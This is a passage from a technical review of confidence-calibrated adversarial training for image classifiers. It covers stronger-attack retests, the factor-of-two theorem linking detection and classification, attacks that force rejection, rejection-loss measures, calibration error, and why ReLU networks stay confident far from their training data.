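| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% | 11.8% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (training budget) | 43.7% | 27.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% | 10.5% | 15.1% |

Both CCAT columns use the same networks and threshold, so only the attack accounts for the differences between them. The largest difference is on SVHN at the doubled budget, where accuracy falls from 62.3% to 9.1%. Adding AutoAttack lowers it further, to 5.5%. Under the old attack, doubling the budget had lowered CCAT's accuracy by less than two points, which should itself have raised doubts.

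The retest overturns one of the main original results. Stutz and his co-authors measured a thresholded robust error of 42.2% for CCAT on SVHN at the doubled budget and 95% TPR, about half that of adversarial training. In the retest, CCAT's robust error with detection is 94.5%. The change of measure can explain at most eight points of the difference, because the retested network rejects 8% of clean pictures. At the doubled budget, the networks with adversarial training and TRADES now do slightly better than CCAT. At the training budget, the gap of 0.8 points between CCAT and adversarial training is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.6 points on 1,000 pictures, so the two are level.

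The retest changes the CIFAR-10 results much less. At the doubled budget, the combined attacks of 2020 had already reached an error of 89.3% at 95% TPR, and the new attack reached 91.2%. The attacks that use only outputs had reached roughly 87% alone. CCAT had never generalised to larger L∞ changes on this dataset, and the better attack confirmed this.

CCAT also has an advantage on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. Its robust accuracy is 75.5%, while the thresholded networks with adversarial training and TRADES get every picture wrong. At the training budget, CCAT still has lower robust accuracy than both.

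The 22-point gap between CCAT and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is partly due to the training recipe. Chen and colleagues trained the adversarial network with weight decay and a learning-rate schedule that other researchers had tuned for adversarial training, but trained CCAT with its original settings, without weight decay. Their adversarially trained network had a robust error of 50.0%, about ten points lower than the adversarially trained network in the 2020 paper. Perhaps CCAT would also improve with a better recipe, but they did not try one. They also trained each network only once.

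Chen's group was promoting its own defence, so it had a reason to attack CCAT hard. That doesn't weaken the result, because each successful attack is a picture within the budget that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, and anyone can check it. A group's motives matter more when it reports that attacks on its own method failed.

The new attack took less than twice the computation of the old one. Trying every combination of nine wrong classes, five starts and three step sizes for 200 steps takes 27,000 steps per picture, or about 54,000 passes through the network. Ten restarts of the old attack take about 30,000 passes, counting the extra pass for backtracking. The added computation was enough to remove most of CCAT's measured robustness on SVHN at the doubled perturbation budget, so the difficulty of the search gives little practical protection. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification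 with Rejection and Recovery*, from later the same year, still claims that CCAT reliably rejects perturbed inputs.

### What the retest implies for other norms

Chen and colleagues used only L∞ attacks, and their "unseen" attacks were L∞ attacks with larger budgets. CCAT's best results in 2020 were against L2, L1 and L0 attacks, which the retest did not include.

It does affect the L2 results, because on colour pictures the L2 budget of 2 permits every L∞ attack at the training budget. Under this L2 budget, the retested networks' robust accuracy with detection is at most 45.3% on SVHN and 27.7% on CIFAR-10, while the errors published in 2020 would allow up to 71.0% and 47.8%. CCAT may still be well ahead of ordinary adversarial training, which had L2 errors above 98%, but its lead is smaller than it looked.

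On the colour datasets, the L1 and L0 budgets are too small to contain the L∞ attacks, so that argument doesn't cover them. The original attacks were probably weakest in these norms. Stutz and colleagues report that choosing a step size for gradient attacks was much harder under L1 and L0 limits, and that the L0 attack often got stuck. A better search with more step sizes raised the error a lot under L∞, so the low L1 and L0 errors need the same test before anyone relies on them.

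The 2020 paper also includes a stricter test in which the attacker can choose any of the unseen attacks for each picture. CCAT's error was 23.9% on MNIST, 61.1% on SVHN and 94.8% on CIFAR-10. These attacks include the larger L∞ budget, so the retest invalidates the SVHN result. Without the larger L∞ attack, CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 was 77.6%, against 93.5% or more for the other networks. The retest does not overturn that lead, but the lead depends on results from the older attacks.

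### What a robust detector implies about classifiers

Researchers had reason to doubt strong detection results well before 2023. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke more defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr then looked for a way to recognise doubtful claims without breaking each defence.

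The factor of two between detection and classification comes from a short proof. Suppose a detector g is robust at distance ε on a picture x with correct class y. This means that g labels x as y, and that it either labels every input within ε of x as y or rejects it. One can use g to build a classifier h that never rejects. Given an input z, h works as follows.

1. If g accepts z, return g's label.
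2. If g rejects z, look through all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that g accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is none, return a random class.

By the theorem, if g is robust on x at distance ε, then h correctly classifies every input within ε/2 of x. To prove this, let z be any input within ε/2 of x.

If g accepts z, it must label z as y, because z is within ε of x. If g rejects z, the search in step 2 must find an accepted input, since g accepts x and x is within ε/2 of z. The search might find a different accepted input, z′, but z′ is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so z′ is within ε of x by the triangle inequality. Since g is robust on x and accepts z′, it must label z′ as y. In both cases h returns y.

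So h makes no more errors at ε/2 than g makes at ε, counted over all test pictures. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Then every input within ε/2 of the result has that wrong label, including the midpoint between it and x. But the midpoint is within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is right, so this cannot happen. The detector also rejects clean pictures within ε/2 of a decision boundary, which lowers clean accuracy.

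The classifier h is impractical because step 2 requires an exact search over a ball in thousands of dimensions. But Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers seem limited by data, since adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures. If that is right, more computation at test time should not help much. So if a detector's reported results imply a far better classifier than any known, either the detector is a major breakthrough or, more likely, the test was weak.

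For 12 of the 14 published detectors Tramèr examined, the reported results imply a classifier more robust than the best known. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had a robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known had 30%. Another detector reportedly succeeded on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9, although the average digit is closer than that to a digit of another class. His main explanation is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, which did not take the detector into account.

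The 14 include both detectors that Stutz's group compared with CCAT, but not CCAT itself. The published results for one of these detectors imply a robust accuracy of 81% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 20/255. When Stutz's group attacked it at 0.03, less than half that distance, its thresholded robust error was 94.1%, so its robust accuracy was at most 5.9%.

The same check applies to CCAT's L2 result on CIFAR-10, a thresholded robust error of 52.2% at distance 2. That error means a robust accuracy with detection of between 45% and 48%, allowing for the clean pictures that the classifier rejects. The theorem then implies that a classifier with that robust accuracy exists at distance 1. The best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35, or about 57% at 1 by linear interpolation. CCAT's figure is below that, so the check gives no reason to doubt the result. The comparison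 is rough, because those classifiers were much larger networks and faced different attacks.

Passing the check is weak evidence, though, as the SVHN result shows. In 2020, CCAT's thresholded robust error at 0.06 was 53.1%, so its robust accuracy was at most 46.9%. Its implied accuracy at 0.03 is no higher, and an ordinary TRADES network reached 52.0% at almost the same distance in tests by Chen and colleagues. CCAT would therefore have passed the check, yet its accuracy fell to 5.5% under stronger attacks. The theorem can expose results that are too good for any known classifier, but a greatly inflated result can still fall below that limit.

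### A checklist for testing

1. Fix the threshold on clean pictures before running any attack, and attack every method in the comparison with the same set of attacks.
2. Maximise whatever score the classifier uses to accept an input, and require a wrong label. Also report the error without the threshold, which shows whether an attack failed to change the label or only failed to be accepted.
3. Search for each wrong class separately, from the clean picture and from random points, with step sizes from about a thirtieth to a third of the budget.
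4. Plot the combined error against the number of runs. If it is still rising, add more runs.
5. Include attacks that use only the network's outputs. If they beat the gradient attacks, the gradient search is failing.
6. Increase the budget step by step. The error should rise clearly, and it should reach 100% once the attacker can replace a picture with an accepted picture of another class.
7. Where one budget contains another, reuse the successful attacks from the smaller one.
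8. Compare the result with the best known classifier at half the distance, and treat a higher figure as a reason to attack again.

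## What it costs to reject slightly changed inputs

Thresholded robust error and robust error with detection both count rejecting an attacked picture as a success, however small the change. They therefore don't measure attacks meant only to make the classifier refuse to answer, and a very small change is enough for such an attack to work against CCAT.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads traffic signs. If someone slightly alters a "speed limit 60" sign and the classifier rejects it, the car may be unable to react properly, and a person has to adjust the speed. The attacker has still stopped the car from reading the sign, even though the car did not misread it.

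In a retest on MNIST, CCAT did well on the usual measures, rejecting only 1.82% of clean digits and reaching 75.5% robust accuracy with detection against changes of up to 0.4. But for 99.3% of the test digits, it rejected at least one version changed by no more than 0.02. That is about five brightness levels out of 255, or one fifteenth of the limit used in training.

### Forcing a rejection

To find these changes, Chen's group searched for the input that minimizes the network's largest class probability. The most probable class can change during the search, which makes the gradient jump, so they replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation. They used the same step sizes, number of steps and starting points as in their search for confident mistakes. The attacker does not need to know the correct class, because the objective depends only on the network's confidence.

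An attacker who wants CCAT to reject inputs can also use the cross-entropy attack. On MNIST, CCAT rejected nearly every image that attack produced.

### Charging for rejection

Chen and colleagues propose a rejection loss that penalizes each rejection according to the size r of the change to the input, and they use two forms of it.

- The step rejection loss is 1 if r is at most α₀ε and 0 otherwise. With α₀ = 0.05, rejecting a change within 5% of the budget is as bad as a mistake, and rejecting a larger one is free.
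- The ramp rejection loss is (1 − r/ε)^t. It falls smoothly from 1 for a clean picture to 0 at the edge of the budget, and a larger t makes it fall faster.

The total robust loss combines these charges with ordinary mistakes:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\max\big\{W(x+\delta),\ R(x+\delta)\,\ell(\|\delta\|)\big\}\Big]$$

W is 1 if the classifier accepts the input but misclassifies it, R is 1 if it rejects the input, and ℓ is the rejection loss. For each picture, the attacker picks the permitted change that gives the highest loss. If some change produces an accepted mistake, the loss is 1. Otherwise, the attacker picks the smallest change that the classifier rejects. If that change uses 5% of the budget, the ramp loss is 0.90 for t = 2 and 0.81 for t = 4. If it uses half of the budget, the losses are 0.25 and 0.06.

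The step loss includes two older measures as special cases. With α₀ = 0, it penalizes rejection only for clean pictures, and the total is the robust error with detection. With α₀ = 1, every rejection within the budget counts as an error, which gives the standard robust error.

The table gives total robust losses at the training budget. The adversarially trained networks also reject low-confidence inputs, with thresholds set the same way as CCAT's.

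| Dataset and training | Step, α₀ = 0 | Step, α₀ = 0.01 | Step, α₀ = 0.05 | Ramp, t = 2 | Ramp, t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CCAT | 0.168 | 0.172 | 0.926 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.087 |
| SVHN, CCAT | 0.547 | 0.629 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.956 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.540 |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 0.723 | 0.729 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.969 |
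| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 0.503 |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT's loss rises from 0.723 to 1.000 when rejecting a picture changed by at most 5% of the budget counts as an error. For all 1,000 test pictures, an attacker can force a mistake or the rejection of a nearly unchanged picture. Adversarial training's loss stays at 0.50 because it trains the network to give the correct answer with full confidence throughout the budget. A tiny change therefore rarely lowers the confidence much.

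CCAT does badly even when the penalty for rejection falls as fast as its own training targets do, so an overly heavy penalty doesn't fully explain its high loss. The ramp loss has the same formula as the power transition, with t in place of ρ. At t = 10, the loss for rejecting an input therefore equals the weight λ that CCAT's training target leaves on the correct label at the same distance. Interpolating between the step losses in the table gives a loss of about 0.93 for CCAT at t = 10 and about 0.50 for adversarial training. The same interpolation reproduces the published CIFAR-10 ramp figures for CCAT.

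### Where rejection starts

These early rejections follow from the training target. Setting the true class's target, λ + (1 − λ)/K with λ = (1 − r/ε)^ρ, equal to the threshold τ and solving for r gives the distance at which a network that fits its targets exactly starts to reject:

$$\frac{r}{\epsilon}=1-\Big(\frac{K\tau-1}{K-1}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

With K = 10 and τ = 0.6, the fraction in brackets is 5/9. The table gives the resulting distances as shares of the budget. It uses the thresholds that Stutz and colleagues found for CCAT with ρ = 10, about 0.6 on SVHN and 0.85 on MNIST.

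| Transition exponent ρ | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 17% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% |
| 4 | 14% | 4% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 1.8% |

On colour pictures with ε = 0.03, 5.7% of the budget is less than half a brightness level, and an 8-bit image file cannot record changes smaller than one level. A CCAT network that has learned its targets perfectly would therefore reject a worst-case change of a single level. It would tolerate changes of up to one level with ρ = 2 and up to three levels with ρ = 1.

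The retest agrees fairly well with this calculation. On MNIST, the calculation puts the start of rejection at 1.8% of the budget. The measured loss barely changes when rejections within 1% count as errors, but jumps to 0.926 at 5%. On the two colour datasets, the attacker can force a rejection or a mistake on every picture at 5%, slightly sooner than the 5.7% in the table, probably because Chen's group rejected 5% rather than 1% of correctly classified clean pictures on these datasets, which raises the threshold. The search for low confidence may also find points where the network's confidence falls below its target.

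Each column of the table uses a fixed τ, but in practice τ depends on the trained network. A smaller ρ keeps the targets around each clean picture higher, so clean confidence and τ would probably rise too. On MNIST, τ was 0.85 for CCAT and 1.00, after rounding, for adversarial training. The 44% for ρ = 1 is therefore probably too high, and the true figure could be closer to the 17% in the next column.

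Even so, the calculation changes how one reads the ablation of ρ, where raising ρ from 1 to 10 lowered the thresholded robust error on CIFAR-10 by about nine points. That measure does not reward accepting a slightly changed image. With τ fixed at 0.6, the same increase in ρ cuts the distance at which rejection starts to about an eighth of what it was. Someone who wanted fewer of these rejections might well have chosen a smaller ρ, though a more gradual transition also weakens the argument that low confidence will extend beyond the perturbation budget.

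A classifier that can reject inputs does not have to reject them after such small changes. Chen and colleagues prove this for two classes by generalising Tramèr's result about detection and classification. They start with an ordinary classifier that is right on every input within (1 + α)/2 times the budget of a picture, and add a rule that rejects any input within (1 − α)/2 times the budget of an input that the classifier labels differently.

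1. It accepts and correctly classifies every change up to a share α of the budget. Everything within (1 − α)/2 of such an input is still within (1 + α)/2 of the original picture, where the labels are all correct, so the rule does not reject it.
2. It never accepts a mistake within the full budget. The proof is the one that turns a classifier robust at half the budget into a detector, with a point (1 + α)/2 of the way to the mistake in place of the midpoint.

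With α = 0, the requirement is robustness at half the budget, as in Tramèr's theorem. If the classifier must also tolerate changes of up to 5% of the budget without rejecting, the requirement rises only to 52.5% of the budget. In principle, then, a classifier can get most of the benefit of rejection without rejecting nearly clean images.

### When refusing is the safer outcome

Chen and colleagues use the traffic sign as an example of harmful rejection, but they also write in the same paper that abstaining in a self-driving car is often much safer than an incorrect decision. Whether a refusal is safe depends on whether a driver or a backup system is ready to take over.

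Suppose every forced refusal has a loss of 0.2, whatever the size of the change, while a mistake or a rejected clean picture has a loss of 1. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.4, CCAT has a robust error with detection of 0.245, and an attacker can force a refusal on all the remaining pictures. Its loss is 0.245 + 0.2 × 0.755, or about 0.40, compared with 1.00 for adversarial training, which gets every picture wrong. CCAT's loss stays lower as long as a refusal has a smaller loss than a mistake. Under the step loss with α₀ = 0.05, however, CCAT's loss is 0.994, which leaves it almost no lead.

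On CIFAR-10 at the training budget, assigning a low loss to refusals does not help CCAT. Its loss would be about 0.78, while adversarial training's would be at most 0.60, even if an attacker could force a refusal on every picture it gets right. CCAT benefits from a low refusal loss only where it also accepts fewer misclassified inputs than adversarial training. In the retest, it does so only on MNIST beyond the training budget. It may also do so under L2, L1 and L0 attacks, but Chen's group did not test those. L2 and L1 attackers can force refusals on colour pictures, since changing every value by 5% of the L∞ budget uses only about 4% of the L2 budget and 20% of the L1 budget.

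The harm done by rejecting an input also depends on who changed it and why. Someone who submits a forged cheque, or a doctored photograph to unlock a phone, gains only if the system accepts it. In such uses, CCAT's rejection of slightly changed inputs does little harm as long as honest users can try again or go to a member of staff. It does more harm when an attacker can alter other people's inputs, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, or when the attacker benefits from delay.

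Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, studied AI agents that schedule maintenance for industrial machines, with a monitor that hands suspicious cases to a person. They point out that an attacker who cannot change an agent's decision may still force the monitor to escalate, which stops the agent from doing useful work. They therefore count forced abstention as a second goal for an attacker, besides changing the decision.

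False alarms can also wear down the people who check them. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack that alters text so that a detector flags it but the classifier still labels it correctly. Moderators who check the flagged text find nothing wrong, lose time, and come to distrust the detector. The company may then abandon it, which would let more ordinary attacks through. A team sized to review the 1.82% of clean digits that CCAT rejected on MNIST could also face up to 55 times as many cases if an attacker altered every input.

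An attacker may also want the system to hand a case to someone else. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) studies a system that passes each query to one of several experts. An attacker can perturb queries so that they go to a less accurate expert, or to an associate who earns money from each one. The operator may also have a motive to reject inputs. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an institution can train a model to have low confidence on chosen groups of inputs without losing accuracy elsewhere, and then deny people service while claiming to be cautious.

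*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) studies people who change their own data to get a favourable decision. According to the paper, the option to abstain never leaves the decision-maker worse off if they use it optimally, however large the penalty for abstaining, because they can choose never to abstain. With CCAT, that choice is mostly gone after training. Lowering τ makes the network reject fewer inputs, but it then accepts more wrong answers, because the flat targets have already made the predicted label easy to change.

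*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis of credit and reoffending decisions under UK law, argues that abstaining can place unfair burdens on the people being judged, and that it is usually better to show the decision-maker the prediction with a warning. That is sensible for a model whose uncertain answers are still mostly right. It would not work for CCAT under attack, because the label shown would be wrong about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10.

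## Whether the confidence is calibrated

A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other confidence value. People will probably read a confidence score this way, but CCAT's training targets are not designed to produce calibrated confidence, despite the method's name.

### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the test pictures into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the pictures:

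$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_k)-\text{conf}(B_k)\big|$$

B_k is the set of pictures in bin k, and N is the total number of pictures. Here is an example with 100 pictures in three bins.

| Confidence | Pictures | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
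| 0.9 to 1.0 | 70 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.049 |

The ECE is 0.074. The classifier is overconfident in the first and last bins and underconfident in the middle one, but the ECE doesn't show this because it averages the absolute gaps between accuracy and confidence. A signed version, which averages accuracy minus confidence, keeps the direction, but gaps of opposite sign cancel. Here it is −0.054, the overall accuracy of 0.83 minus the average confidence of 0.884.

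A classifier can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. In the two-input problem from Stutz et al.'s theorem, with 70% of the data in one class, the adversarially trained classifier has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. The CCAT classifier is always right on clean data, but its confidence is 0.85 on the more common input and 0.65 on the other, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21.

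### What the name means

The word "calibrated" in "confidence-calibrated adversarial training" means that training ties confidence to the distance from a clean picture. With ρ = 10, the target for the true class is about 0.10 at half the budget, whether or not the attack has changed the label. If the network were right on 85% of the pictures changed by that amount, a calibrated confidence would be 0.85, so a network that fits its targets would be underconfident by 0.75.

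Ordinary training pushes towards calibration, because cross-entropy is lowest when each predicted probability equals the actual frequency of that class. CCAT's targets for attacked images differ from those frequencies by design.

Calibration also depends on which inputs the classifier receives, and an attacker can choose them. The cross-entropy attack made the MNIST network misclassify every picture, so even a uniform prediction over the ten digits would be overconfident by 0.1.

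An attacker who looks for confident mistakes can do much more damage to calibration. On SVHN, where the threshold was about 0.6, the 2020 attacks found an accepted mistake for about 38% of the test pictures. If an attacker submits those mistakes and low-confidence versions of all the other pictures, every answer with confidence above 0.6 is wrong, and these answers alone add at least 0.38 × 0.6, or 0.23, to the ECE.

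### The only calibration error measured for CCAT

Stutz and colleagues published thresholded errors, ROC curves and confidence histograms, but no calibration error. Qin, Wang and colleagues measured it in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020), using CCAT as a baseline for their own method, AR-AdaLS. They trained the same large network with each method and averaged the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean test images over four runs. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

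| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| CCAT | 2.37% | 7.95% |
| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
| Label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.64% | 2.27% |

CCAT's calibration error is about the same as that of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and clearly higher on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing, which needs no attacks, has less than half of CCAT's error on both datasets.

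The result probably overstates how well CCAT as published is calibrated. Qin's group trained it with a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.03 because they found that smaller budgets helped calibration. Their attack also used steps of 0.025, two and a half times the budget. If these were ordinary signed steps, a single one would push almost every pixel value to the edge of the budget, and nearly every attacked picture would get a uniform target. Training would then have hardly used the gradual transition in CCAT's targets.

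Qin and colleagues do not report whether CCAT was over- or underconfident. They tested several methods on images with artificial corruptions such as blur or noise, but not CCAT. Nobody seems to have published a calibration error for CCAT on attacked or shifted data, or for the networks in the 2020 paper.

AR-AdaLS uses adversarial examples in a different way. Qin's group first measured, for three ordinary networks, the smallest L2 change that would alter the answer on each clean test picture. They then split the pictures into ten equal groups by that distance. The networks were overconfident in every group, and in general the more easily an attack could change the answer, the larger the calibration error. (On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the group that was easiest to attack was an exception.)

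AR-AdaLS softens the labels of clean training images by a separate amount for each group. After every epoch, it compares confidence with accuracy on the matching group of held-out images and softens the labels further if confidence is higher. Its targets therefore depend on measured accuracy, whereas CCAT uses a fixed formula. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AR-AdaLS cut the average ECE from 16.7% to 6.4% on a smaller network.

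### Adversarially trained networks tend to be underconfident

There is much more evidence on ordinary adversarial training. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, work out its effect on confidence for two classes. Let z be the true probability of class A for some input, and suppose an attacker can lower the predicted probability of either class by β. If the network predicts α for class A, its average loss under attack is

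$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives α = z − β(2z − 1). If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the network learns to predict 0.74, so it is underconfident on the clean input. The proof treats β as fixed, although adversarial training is supposed to reduce it, and assumes that training reaches the optimum, so it explains the direction of the error better than its size.

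Ledda and colleagues then measured the signed error (accuracy minus confidence) of 23 adversarially robust networks from RobustBench, so positive values mean underconfidence. Their printed formula reverses the two terms, but their plots and their description of the sign fit this order. On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident, by 0.09 to 0.39, and the other had an error of −0.01. On ImageNet, seven of eight were underconfident, by 0.06 to 0.19. The most underconfident network classified 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its average confidence was about 47%.

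*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks with normally trained versions of the same architectures. It found that the robust networks were consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data. The paper measures overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers, so a network can score better just by being less confident about everything.

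Their ECE figures are harder to use. On clean CIFAR-10 images, they report an average of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones. Most of the ordinary networks are about 95% accurate, and an overconfident network with that accuracy has an average gap between confidence and accuracy of at most 0.05. The 0.67 therefore can't be the usual ECE, but it could be the largest gap in any single bin, which their general formula also allows.

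A larger study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, including Schiele, 2025), measured 326 ImageNet networks and found no calibration benefit from adversarial training. Eleven of the networks had adversarially trained counterparts, whose average calibration error was slightly higher (0.0068 compared with 0.0056), though the difference was only weakly significant. These figures are small, and not comparable with the others here, because they combine the ECE with a second measure computed class by class. Across all 326 networks, robustness and calibration had no significant correlation.

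Hesse and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only networks like the ones Grabinski's group had tested on ImageNet. The earlier finding held, with an ECE of 0.272 for ordinary networks and 0.088 for robust ones. Whether adversarial training improves calibration seems to depend largely on how badly calibrated the ordinary networks in the comparison are. The evidence that it lowers confidence is much more consistent.

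### A threshold needs only the right order

Rejection depends on ranking, meaning whether wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. Squaring every confidence would ruin the calibration of a calibrated network, turning 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.36, but it would keep the order the same. The threshold at 99% TPR would move from τ to τ², and the classifier would accept exactly the same pictures.

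*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a two-class text classifier that was about 89% accurate, but whose average confidence on clean text was 50.00007%, barely above the 50% minimum. Its calibration error was about 39 points, yet a confidence threshold could still separate right answers from wrong ones if the right ones had slightly higher confidence.

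A classifier's confidence can also be calibrated but useless for rejection. The adversarially trained classifier in the two-input problem has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is 0.7 on both inputs, so a threshold must accept all of its answers or none of them.

Calibration matters when the threshold is derived from costs, as in Chow's rule. If the classifier is underconfident, the rule rejects answers that are right often enough to accept. CCAT avoids this problem because its threshold does not depend on costs.

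Grabinski and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. These are the results for two architectures on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Training | Clean pictures | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.96 |

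Adversarial training makes the ranking slightly worse on clean pictures and much better under attack. An area of 0.09 means the ordinary network is usually more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. But the figures of 0.96 are probably too high, because standard PGD does not search for confident mistakes.

### What temperature scaling can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by one number, T, before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers the confidence and a T below 1 raises it. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the confidence is 0.67 at T = 1, 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5. The predicted class never changes, because dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in the same order. Practitioners usually choose T on held-out data after training.

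Fitting a single temperature works well when a network's confidence is too high almost everywhere or too low almost everywhere. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, fitted one temperature to each of four overconfident models. Averaged over 20 random splits of the data, the expected calibration error (ECE) on the half not used for fitting fell by a factor of 3.5 to 6, for example from 0.198 to 0.035 for Mistral-7B.

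Temperature scaling works less well on data unlike those used to choose the temperature T. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by two thirds on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, but only from 18.2% to 14.0% on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures.

Most adversarially trained networks are underconfident on clean images, so a T below 1 should help there, but it would also raise their confidence under attack. Ledda and colleagues attacked their networks to make them as confident as possible, and most of the CIFAR-10 networks did not become overconfident because they were so underconfident to begin with. Lowering T would remove much of that margin.

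This problem is harder for CCAT because no single temperature can correct both of its errors. CCAT is probably underconfident on pictures with small harmless changes, which calls for a T below 1, and it is overconfident on the mistakes a strong attack finds, which calls for a T above 1.

Adjusting the temperature T also can't reliably fix the ranking. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores, so T never affects the order. The order can change when there are more classes. Suppose picture A's top score is 1 ahead of a single rival, with the other eight classes far behind, and picture B's top score is 2 ahead of nine equal rivals. At T = 1, the confidence is 0.73 for A and 0.45 for B. At T = 0.25, it is 0.98 for A and 0.997 for B, so B now ranks higher. This helps only if B is right and A is wrong, and choosing T for good calibration doesn't ensure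 that. If an attack has given a wrong class a large lead over every other class, the classifier stays confident in the mistake at any moderate temperature.

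## Inputs unlike the training data

CCAT rejects any input whose confidence falls below a threshold, whether or not anyone has attacked it. It might therefore also reject out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind not found in the training data.

- Natural images from another collection, such as SVHN house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. No class is right, so the network should reject them all.
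- Random noise that an attacker has adjusted to raise the network's confidence. Stutz and colleagues call these distal adversarial examples, because they start far from any real picture.
- Corrupted versions of familiar pictures, such as a blurred dog. These still have a right answer, so a classifier that rejects all of them is not doing well.

### Why networks are confident far from their data

Most image classifiers are ReLU networks. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and the other layers mostly multiply by fixed weights and add constants. As long as the same units stay active, each class score is therefore a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The input space splits into finitely many regions, each with its own weights and constants.

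*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost any input x, a ReLU network's confidence on αx approaches 1 as the scaling factor α grows.

1. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one of them.
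2. In that region, each class score is α times a fixed slope, plus a constant.
3. The class with the steepest slope eventually takes the lead, and its lead over every other class keeps growing with α.
4. The softmax turns a lead that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose two classes have scores of 0.5α and 0.3α + 1. At α = 1, the second class has the higher confidence, 0.69. At α = 10, the first class has the higher confidence, 0.73, and at α = 50 its confidence is 0.9999.

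The theorem assumes that no region gives two classes identical weights. Hein and his co-authors consider identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the scores by a constant only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence. A confidence threshold doesn't help either, because the confidence exceeds any threshold below 1 once α is large enough.

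CCAT's ResNet-20 is also a ReLU network, and CCAT sets training targets only within the perturbation budget, so nothing in the method prevents high confidence on inputs scaled far from the training data. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because it needs unlimited scaling and pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. In their test, they scaled up random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1, which put the images far outside the permitted range. When they moved the scaled images back into that range, the network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them.

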